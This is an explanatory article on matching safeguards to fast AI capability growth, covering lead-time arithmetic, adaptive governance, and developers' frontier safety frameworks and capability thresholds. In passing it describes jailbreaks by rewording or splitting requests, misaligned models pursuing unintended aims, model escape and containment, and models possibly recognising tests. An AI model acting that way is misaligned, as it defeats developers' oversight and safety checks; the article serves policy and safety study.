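# Planning for fast AI capability growth and AI vulnerabilities together

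## What has to be planned for together

Planning for AI capability growth and AI vulnerabilities together means trying to have safeguards ready by the time more capable AI models make them necessary. Capability growth is how quickly new AI models become able to do more. Researchers measure it by scores on standard tests (benchmarks), by the length of the tasks a model can finish, or by how well a model predicts text. A vulnerability is a weakness that can allow AI capability to cause harm. A safeguard is any measure that reduces a vulnerability, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a repair to faulty software, or training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. The subject mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

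AI capabilities tend to grow faster than protections can be put in place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which rules that come too early may be useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. A plan that accounts for the pace of only capability growth or only protection can fail even if it is otherwise sensible. A government might spend two years preparing for the models that existed when it began, or a company might train a stronger model on schedule while nobody has repaired the software it can break into.

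### Two senses of vulnerability

Some weaknesses lie in the AI system itself. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording the request or breaking it into smaller steps. This category also includes model theft and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Other weaknesses lie in the world around the system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software within weeks. People had written those flaws, some presumably long before the model existed, but the model made them easier to find. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. The owner of an unpatched server has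 to fix it, because a filter on Anthropic's model can't.

The distinction matters because different people can fix each kind of weakness, and because fixing one can sometimes make up for not fixing the other. A model that gives away attack instructions does less damage where the target is already secure. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point, that assessors should look beyond dangerous capabilities to risk in its social setting, including vulnerabilities. Fixes to the model are harder to rely on once a developer releases it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall it, and users can strip out the safeguards more easily, so most of the protection has to come from defenses outside the model. The two kinds of weakness can also merge. If hospitals, banks and schools all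 build on the same few models, a fault in one model exposes all of them.

### AI research automation and recursive self-improvement

AI research automation, the use of AI models to develop further AI models, is well under way. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

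AI research involves choosing experiments and interpreting results as well as writing code. In one trial, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the trial is better evidence about carrying out research than about deciding what is worth researching. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company has reached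 its goal of an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks under human direction, and is working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The extreme case of this development is recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio regards the modern version as speculative. Anthropic writes that AI has not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it is not inevitable.

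Planners face difficulties well before that point, however. If today's models speed up research, the next models arrive sooner and, being better, speed it up further. That leaves fewer months to put in place everything that should be ready before the next model. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues warn that if each advance also makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years". How far this has gone is uncertain. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously had in two, but Anthropic commissioned that estimate and, as Salvaggio notes, redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Developers already treat the possibility as a danger in its own right. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among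 the companies whose safety policies cover AI-driven AI research. Google DeepMind is concerned that someone could misuse such models to develop or spread other powerful models unsafely.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the pace of the whole. This happened at Anthropic when Claude began producing more code than people could review. Such limits may slow protection more than capability. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, as Anthropic points out, or bring an election forward. Many safeguards include steps like these, such as a vaccine trial or a vote on a bill. If protection has more of them than AI research does, automation will widen the gap between capability and protection even when both sides use it equally.

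Even if AI capability growth stopped, the ten thousand flaws would still need patching. Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls at today's level, gains compound while people still set the direction, or AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely.

### Three things a plan can change

What can a joint plan act on? Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, has supplied a useful map. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, pictures AI capability as a single line. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its "safety range" extends to the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range, and what Carlsmith calls security factors determine whether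 that happens:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It extends the range.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of AI development involves. It locates the frontier and the range, and estimates where the next step would put them.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. It keeps the frontier from leaving the range.

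Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime has melted.

The essay is mainly about loss of control, where AI systems escape human direction, but Carlsmith notes that the model extends to other risks that rise with capability. The model also covers both senses of vulnerability because it counts "hardening" the world as safety progress, so a better filter and a patched server both extend the range. Carlsmith says the model leaves out a lot. Capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and there are many developers, each with its own frontier and range, so one company's caution does not protect anyone from a careless rival. Carlsmith also describes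 a looser factor behind the other three, "backdrop capacity", which is how wealthy, healthy, well-informed and well-governed a society is in general.

The main positions on joint planning depend on these factors to different degrees. Adaptive governance, in which rule-makers design rules to be revised as monitoring brings new evidence, depends first on risk evaluation, because rule-makers need it to decide what to revise. Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published policies that tie stronger safeguards to stated levels of dangerous ability. Developers need risk evaluation to detect when a model has reached such a level, safety progress to have the safeguard ready, and restraint if it is not ready. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting them, using restraint to allow more time for risk evaluation and safety progress. *OpenAI details how AI is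 accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged the industry to adopt pacing in September 2026.

Those who want to stop development rely almost entirely on restraint, usually because they doubt that safety progress can come soon enough. Advocates of resilience, society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, rely on the world-hardening part of safety progress and on backdrop capacity. Much of their work can start before anyone knows which model will be dangerous. Those who would leave development unplanned also rely on backdrop capacity, and on whatever safety progress companies and users make for their own reasons.

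Some plans combine several measures. In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted outside auditors to have deep access to models, and governments to be ready to halt development until adequate protections existed.

The argument for including restraint is that "safety progress takes time," as Carlsmith (2026) writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and this holds even if AI systems end up doing most of the safety research. Carlsmith puts particular weight on "building the brakes", meaning having the option to slow down before anyone knows whether they will need it.

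AI labour can strengthen all three security factors by finding and fixing software flaws, running safety tests, or helping rival states check that each is keeping an agreement. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of even more capable AI. In the other, safe access to better AI improves the security factors, which makes the next level of AI safe to use. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. If capability research runs on AI labour while safety research still depends on human labour, Carlsmith expects disaster, at least where the technical problem is fairly hard and restraint is weak.

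### Lead time: an illustration

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the length of task an AI model can complete doubles every *D* months, and that a safeguard takes *L* months to build. By the time the safeguard is ready, task length will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

If the length of the tasks AI models can manage doubles every 7 months, it grows fourfold while a safeguard that takes 14 months is being developed. If models could manage eight-hour tasks when work on the safeguard began, they can manage 32-hour tasks, or four working days, when it is finished. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, task length grows sixteenfold over the same period, to 128 hours, or sixteen working days. Both rates are plausible, since Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven.

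| Doubling time | Time to build the safeguard | Doublings meanwhile | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 3.5 months | 14 months | 4 | 16 times |
| 3.5 months | 7 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 5.25 months | 10.5 months | 2 | 4 times |

To get back to fourfold growth, the builders can finish the safeguard in 7 months, or developers can slow growth until the doubling time is 7 months again. The last row combines a somewhat quicker safeguard with somewhat slower growth. Forecasters could also help by seeing the need 7 months sooner. Half the work would then be complete by the time it would otherwise have started, and only two doublings would remain. Building faster, seeing the need sooner and slowing growth correspond to Carlsmith's factors.

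The ratio of *L* to *D* has to hold steady. A safeguard team that works twice as fast gains nothing if capability also grows twice as fast. Recursive self-improvement would be the extreme case. If the first doubling took 7 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the doublings would take 7, 3.5, 1.75 months and so on, for a total of 14 months. In theory, capability would pass every limit before the 14-month safeguard was finished. In practice, something would run short first, most likely computing power, but a safeguard that would be ready in good time at a steady growth rate could still come far too late.

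The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough measure of how dangerous it is. A model that can work for sixteen days is not necessarily four times as dangerous as one that can work for four, because the harm depends on who uses it and what they can access. A small gain that lets a model break into systems unaided could matter more than a large gain in writing routine software.

Growth is also uneven across skills. Bengio and colleagues call current capabilities "jagged" because systems that excel at hard problems still fail at some easy ones, and particular abilities can appear suddenly while the average improves smoothly. There may therefore be much more or much less time to prepare a safeguard against a specific skill than the trend suggests. Estimates of current capability also depend on how reliable a model must be to count as capable. In 2025 the best models could complete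 software tasks of about two and a half hours 50% of the time, but for 80% reliability the limit was 20 to 30 minutes.

The time needed to build a safeguard can also change, because some safeguards improve as AI becomes more capable. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. But Bengio, Hinton and colleagues found in 2024 that only some aspects of robustness, meaning dependable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. They expected most of the hard safety problems to need dedicated research whatever the size of the model.

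### Where the positions part

Safeguards tied to thresholds depend on early warning, but much of the work on resilience can begin without it. People disagree about whether protections can keep up with capability. Those who would stop development think they cannot, at least with present methods, while those who would leave it unplanned think protections will keep up well enough without central direction. Competition can also make plans hard to follow. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and governments face a similar choice with rival states. There is also disagreement about what slower growth would achieve. Advocates of pacing expect the extra months to be used for protection, while sceptics expect less cautious developers to use them to catch up.

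## Anticipatory and adaptive governance: planning without a reliable forecast

Planners don't know how fast AI will improve, so they can't work backwards from a forecast to decide when to start building each safeguard. Advocates of anticipatory and adaptive governance think institutions can still prepare for several possible futures (anticipation) and change their plans as evidence arrives (adaptation). Most people who recommend one approach recommend both.

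### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that arises with any new technology. Early on, society could still change the technology's course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*) because people have built around the technology. Collingridge called this entrenchment. For example, a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around one AI model will resist any rule that takes the model away.

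Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as early or late. With frontier AI it can be both at once, because today's models are already entrenched in many workplaces and the models that worry planners most do not exist yet.

The dilemma is real but not absolute. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed several decades of environmental and safety regulation and found that industrial democracies had often managed risks well. Sometimes the technology was new but the harm was familiar, since even a new kind of engine emits known chemicals. Nuclear power and civil aviation could fail in ways that were hard to predict, but a limited number of competent operators controlled the dangerous equipment and could build in several layers of protection. Regulation still tended to come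 late. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started reducing emissions. Parson counts this as success only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

Parson had more trouble finding successes where a technology caused harm in a newly discovered way, where the harm depended heavily on how people reacted, or where the technology was hard to define. AI is one of the examples given for the last group. Parson was writing before today's chatbots, and AI now looks like a more mixed case. Breaking into unpatched software is a familiar harm, and training frontier models is a bit like nuclear power because only a few companies do it, though the comparison no longer holds once a developer releases an open-weight model.

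Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can cheaply reverse, rather than relying on better forecasting. Genus and Stirling describe "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. Keeping several technical options open lowers this cost, as does building many small units instead of a few huge ones. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure all raise it, and the data centres behind frontier AI have all four.

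### Foresight, engagement and integration

The political scientist David Guston developed a more active response while studying nanotechnology. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts, which *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) had already combined. Foresight means exploring a range of plausible futures. Engagement means involving the public before the important choices are made. Integration means bringing social and ethical questions into the laboratory, where researchers can still act on them.

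For AI, foresight might produce a scenario in which models find software flaws faster than owners can repair them. Engagement would include asking hospital staff which systems they could not go a day without. Integration would mean that the models' developers use those answers when deciding who gets access to the models first.

Guston's critics said that nanotechnology was too vague to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that working closely with scientists made social researchers complicit in scientific overconfidence. Guston addresses these criticisms and concludes that anticipatory governance can help steer technology toward humane ends, though it may not be a complete solution. Public ignorance is less of an obstacle with AI, which many people use at work. The worry about complicity applies more readily, because outside researchers often depend on AI companies for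 access to their models.

### How an adaptive plan works

Foresight produces a set of possible futures, but planners still have to decide what to do now. Two bodies of work on policy under uncertainty address that decision.

Planned adaptive regulation comes from the study of health, safety and environmental rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveys American examples and starts from the principle that old rules should match what experts know today, not just what they knew when the rules were adopted. Regulators therefore need to arrange in advance for both a review and the evidence it will use.

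*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) outlines adaptive licensing for medicines, in which a regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, but conditionally and only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. Doctors then record those patients' outcomes in registries and electronic health records, and the regulator uses the results to adjust the drug's label and licence. The International Risk Governance Council held a conference on such methods in 2016, and its *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) includes sessions on natural hazards, self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

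Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that grew out of Dutch water management, adds a map of what to do next. Raising a dike protects a town until the sea rises by a certain amount, and then the town needs another measure. Planners work out the point at which each measure stops being good enough and which other measures can follow it. They try to avoid early choices that close off later ones, such as building houses on land that a bigger dike would need.

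An adaptive plan of this kind has five steps:

1. Set objectives. Planners say what they want to protect and what would count as failure.
2. Choose signposts, the measurements that will show whether the plan is still adequate.
3. Set triggers, the signpost readings at which an agreed action begins. AI companies' capability thresholds are one kind of trigger.
4. Prepare the actions, including the money and legal powers they need, before anything sets them off.
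5. Fix review dates, when planners reconsider the whole plan, including the objectives and signposts.

### A worked example: protecting hospitals

Suppose a health ministry is worried that criminals will use AI to break into hospital computers. The numbers here are invented.

The ministry's objective is for hospitals to keep treating patients during a cyberattack. Its main signpost is the longest hacking task that the best open-weight model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, which is currently 4 hours. The ministry tracks open-weight models because criminals can remove their safeguards. It also tracks how quickly hospitals install software patches and how soon attacks follow a patch's release.

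The ministry's security staff think current defences will fail once models can complete 64-hour tasks, which is four doublings away. Better defences would take eight months to build. When the ministry should start building them depends on how fast the models improve.

| Doubling time | Models reach 64 hours | Work has to start | Task length at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Month 32 | Month 24 | 32 hours |
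| 4 months | Month 16 | Month 8 | 16 hours |
| 2 months | Month 8 | Now | 4 hours |

A trigger at 32 hours would be fine if progress is slow but disastrous if it is fast. Starting everything now would be safe in all three cases, but the ministry might spend a lot of money two years too early.

The ministry can do better by splitting the work in half. It spends the first four months listing equipment, signing repair contracts and practising with paper records, which is cheap and useful whatever happens. The other four months of work, replacing old machines and dividing up hospital networks, are expensive and disrupt the wards. The ministry starts the cheap half now and the expensive half when models reach 16 hours. Even at the fastest rate, models take four months to get from 16 hours to 64, so the defences are ready just in time. At the slowest rate, the ministry doesn't have to begin the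 expensive work until month 16.

The prepared actions are the building work, which already has a budget and contracts, and an emergency power to disconnect remote access if an attack comes early.

Reviews take place every three months. At the fastest rate, the models' task length would grow almost threefold between reviews. With six-monthly reviews it would grow eightfold, so a ministry could see a task length of 8 hours, decide to wait, and find 64 hours at the next review. The trigger therefore has to apply as soon as someone tests a new model. The reviews are for questions that the trigger doesn't cover, such as whether task length is still the right measure.

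The 64-hour estimate is probably the weakest part of the plan. Preparing for several growth rates does not protect the ministry if that estimate is wrong. If defences fail at 32 hours instead, the new ones arrive just in time at the middle growth rate and two months late at the fastest.

### Proposals for AI

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has applied anticipatory governance to AI in the broadest terms. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Strategic intelligence, gathering information for long-term decisions, is the closest to choosing signposts. It includes the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify reports of AI-related harms and hazards in the international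 press.

Perset and colleagues acknowledge that press reports probably give an incomplete and unrepresentative picture. The monitor is also better at detecting problems that have already surfaced than abilities nobody has misused yet. For those, the OECD relies on foresight methods such as expert surveys, scenarios and scans for early signs of change. Its expert group on AI futures identified 21 potential benefits, 38 potential risks and 66 possible policy responses, then chose priorities. This is useful groundwork, but to turn it into a plan, a government would still have to decide which reading on which signpost triggers which response. The OECD paper mainly maps existing initiatives and offers little evidence about whether they have led to better decisions.

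In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) argue that legislators tend to write a statute and then leave it unchanged for five or ten years, which suits mature industries but not AI. Their main example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Before it passed, lawmakers had to add provisions for the general models behind systems like ChatGPT, because those models did not fit the original risk categories. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective against these models if they had become popular after it passed.

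Reuel and Undheim also criticise the Act for identifying the riskiest general-purpose models by the amount of computation used in training. More efficient methods could make a dangerous model fall below the threshold, and developers could train several models just under it. The Act is more adaptive on this point than they suggest. They say it has no provision for updating the threshold, but Article 51 allows the Commission to amend it.

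Reuel and Undheim propose standing committees inside government, made up of permanent officials and invited outside experts. The law would schedule revisions in advance and give the committees' recommendations a shorter route to approval. Governments would try this with a few rules first. Because fast revision can mean shallow analysis and weak oversight, Reuel and Undheim would add outside reviews and set periods for public consultation. They would also publish timetables and phase new rules in, since frequent changes make it hard for businesses to plan.

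*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) contains the most complete proposal for public bodies. Xavier proposes that ministries, courts and regulators have arrangements that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at about its current rate or speeds up substantially. The proposal draws on OECD scenarios for 2030. The OECD gave no probabilities for these scenarios because it did not think the evidence could rule any of them out.

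In Xavier's six-layer framework, an institution monitors what AI models can do, and sorts its own uses of AI by type of risk, by sector and by how easily it could reverse an error. It then writes if-then triggers, so that a new capability or a pattern of incidents automatically leads to tighter access, independent review or suspension. It uses several overlapping safeguards instead of relying on one. It redesigns the work around the AI system, including who is responsible and who can overrule the system. Finally, it reviews all of this on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months.

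Sorting by reversibility is a good idea, and close to Collingridge's advice. A tax office can correct a wrongly worded letter much more easily than a wrongful prosecution, so it can more safely experiment with the letters. But Xavier has not tested the framework and gives no trigger values. The hospital example suggests that these are the hard part, and an agency without technical staff would struggle to set them.

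### Hype and present harms

Some people think that planning for future AI is itself harmful. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this kind of argument about nanotechnology. He objected that writers begin with "if this were possible" and then move on to consequences that demand attention now, as though the technology were already on its way. The blog post *Against nanoethics* quotes his complaint that "ethical concern is a scarce resource", which people should not waste on incredible futures. For AI, the worry is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms such as fraud and discrimination, and makes AI companies' marketing more believable.

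In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) accepts that people are bad at predicting how technology will change society, citing early claims that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions. But Lazar thinks anticipation needs only conditional claims. Researchers can ask what hazards would follow if AI agents became reliable, without predicting that they will. Lazar says they should stay within the "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about current AI and institutions.

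Lazar also denies that attention to future risks must take attention away from present ones. Lazar thinks that whether one cause crowds out another is an empirical question that nobody can settle by assertion. This seems right about public attention, but a regulator with ten staff has to choose between present and future risks.

Lazar's best evidence is the work on biased algorithms. Researchers showed early that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against disadvantaged groups, and they proposed ways to prevent it. The harm has been smaller than their papers might have led people to fear, and Lazar credits the warnings. That is plausible but hard to check, because the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the researchers had overestimated the danger.

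Nordmann's later paper *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* challenges anticipatory governance more deeply, arguing that people can prepare well without knowing anything special about the future. Firefighters, for example, train for a plane hitting a nuclear plant because planes do crash. Trying to imagine a transformed world is different, since the people living in it will have changed too. It can also distract policymakers, who Nordmann thinks missed the rise of fracking, an old idea, because they expected the future of energy to come from the latest science.

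This criticism applies only weakly to the hospital plan, because criminals already attack hospitals and the ministry is preparing for more attacks of the same kind. It applies much more to plans for a world after recursive self-improvement. Lazar accepts that looking beyond the technological horizon is probably a bad strategy in general, but suspects that even transformative AI lies within that horizon. The disagreement is about whether such AI will resemble today's systems and arrive in a world still roughly like this one. If so, Lazar thinks people can prepare procedures now and adapt them at short notice.

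### Who does the anticipating

AI developers know the most about what their next models might do, but they may be poorly equipped to foresee the effects. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, draw on earlier research to argue that computer scientists often consider this impossible or believe that their choices make no difference. When they do try to anticipate effects, they tend to focus on technical errors and rarely implement remedies.

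Katzman and colleagues think the solution is a better process, with four stages: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. They imagine the US Department of Veterans Affairs offering a mental health chatbot to veterans waiting to see a counsellor. Engineers might look for harmful replies, while a group that also included veterans and social scientists could notice that heavy use of the chatbot might become an excuse for cutting counselling. The department could then commit in advance not to use the chatbot to save money.

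They would judge such a process by how well people carried it out and acted on it, not by whether their predictions came true, because a prevented harm never appears. They also want regulators to hold developers who skip steps liable if harm follows. This approach is fair to careful developers, but a team could follow every step and still spend its time on the wrong dangers, and a regulator looking only at the process might not notice.

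### Slow reviews and weaker rules

Even a well-run review may come too late. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that AI-accelerated research could make a governance framework obsolete within months of its introduction. The AI Act took more than three years to pass. The think tank still favours adaptive rules, but it also wants governments to have more technical staff and scenarios with specific numbers.

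Automatic triggers are the best reply to this objection, because they let an institution act without waiting for a meeting. But they only work for dangers that someone thought to measure. For other dangers, somebody needs the authority to act quickly. Parson would delegate more decisions to bodies with technical expertise, including some decisions about what the rules cover, and accepts that this moves power away from elected bodies. People who want adaptive governance to keep up with AI probably have to accept some of that shift in power.

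The same flexibility makes it easier to weaken the rules. Every review gives companies another chance to lobby, and developers have already loosened some of their own safety commitments. Reuel and Undheim list capture by industry among the risks of adaptive governance. They suggest paying for a group of independent experts, like the UN's climate science panel, to assess AI risks, but they discuss capture less than the other drawbacks.

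Parson argues that governments that act before they have good evidence must be able to relax controls as well as tighten them. Otherwise an early overreaction becomes permanent, and legislators who foresee that may refuse to act at all. The danger is that rules will be weakened because a company complained, not because the evidence changed. Legislators can guard against this by making rules harder to loosen than to tighten. In Xavier's framework, the automatic triggers only tighten controls, so any loosening has to wait for a review. A law could go further and require published evidence and an outside assessment before a rule is relaxed. Reuel and Undheim's shorter route to approval, by contrast, would speed up changes in both directions.

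## Frontier safety frameworks: safeguards tied to capability thresholds

Xavier's proposal for public bodies leaves the trigger values blank, but AI companies have written triggers for themselves. Twelve companies have published frameworks, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most of these frameworks are based on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, protection Y must be in place".

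Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written before he joined Anthropic, makes the general case for tying safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, a company might promise that if one of its models can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it won't release the model until it has safeguards that reliably keep novices from getting that help.

A major attraction of these frameworks is that people don't have to agree on when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects a model that crosses the threshold next year can sign the same promise as someone who thinks it is decades away, and if the sceptic is right, the promise requires little more than some testing. The frameworks also avoid part of the Collingridge dilemma, because the company commits itself early, when it has no finished product to defend, but takes on most of the burden only once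 there is evidence of danger.

Promising to have safeguards ready before a model reaches a capability threshold also gives engineers a deadline. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under the first version of Anthropic's policy the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic still counts the pressure this put on its teams as one of the policy's successes.

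If-then promises still require some forecasting. If a safeguard takes six months to build, someone has to foresee the capability at least six months ahead, or the company has to be willing to wait for the safeguard.

### From a threat to a decision

A commitment starts with a threat model, which describes who could do harm, how, and what the AI would contribute. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* works backwards from catastrophic outcomes. One of these is large-scale casualties or financial loss from attacks on popular software through flaws its makers don't know about. In Meta's scenario, an AI system finds and exploits, at much lower cost, flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Meta then asks which abilities a model would need to make that possible.

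The threat model determines the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches a second threshold, for new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. The second threat comes from a few capable teams rather than many amateurs, so safeguards against it must withstand much stronger attackers.

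A company can't ask novices to build a weapon and see whether they succeed. It has to use substitute tests, such as questions about laboratory work, and set a warning line some way below the level it considers dangerous. The size of this safety margin should depend on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long the safeguard takes to build. If the dangerous level is *C*, capability doubles every *D* months, tests take place every *T* months and the safeguard takes *L* months to build, the warning line should be no higher than

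*C* / 2^((*T* + *L*)/*D*).

The formula adds *T* to *L* because a model might pass the warning line the day after a test. Suppose the danger begins with 40-hour tasks, and both *T* and *L* are three months. The warning line then belongs at 20 hours if the doubling time is six months, 10 hours if it is three months, and 2.5 hours if it is six weeks. Many harmless models would cross a line set at 2.5 hours.

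Anthropic's first policy set a fixed sixfold buffer and required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company moved to testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. It said the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The same revision replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of further progress, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Each change is reasonable by itself, but a longer gap between tests calls for a larger margin, and outsiders could no longer check whether the margin had grown.

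When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have the corresponding safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues sort these into containment measures, which stop people from stealing the model and stop the model from escaping, and deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring. If these are not enough, the developer needs assurance processes that provide positive evidence of safety.

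The best-known assurance process is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers typically argue that the model can't do the harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Inability is probably the easiest to show, but that argument stops holding as models improve.

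Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misaligned models in a similar way, as eight numbered claims. The third is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and is still unknown to Anthropic. The sixth is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's other protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third claim, and critics can see that this is the one to challenge. Anthropic also lists weaknesses, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

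OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each then decide whether to go ahead, and none of them gives an outsider a veto. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides.

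Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds analyses between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model is significantly riskier.

### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Older industries write if-then commitments more precisely. They pair a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the protections work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. Stelling and colleagues think a company should justify each pair by showing that the remaining risk stays below its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept.

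In an example with invented numbers, a company accepts at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty biological attack. Its experts estimate that, without safeguards, a model scoring 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would create a 2% chance per year. The safeguards therefore have to remove 95% of the risk, since 2% × 0.05 = 0.1%. To test them, the company might hire people to attempt misuse and measure the share of attempts the safeguards stop. The rule would then be that if a model scores 60%, the safeguards must stop 95% of attempts. To allow for mistakes, the company might instead require the safeguards to stop 98% of attempts once a model scores 50%.

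The pairing makes it easier to see assumptions that would be hidden in a vaguer promise. This company has assumed that stopping 95% of attempts removes 95% of the risk, which is wrong if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A better control indicator might be how many hours skilled testers need to get past the safeguards.

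The company also needs the 0.1%. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can say why the second number should be 95% and not 80%.

### OpenAI's critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

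The Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, pointed out that the 2025 text did not specify the safeguards for this level. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

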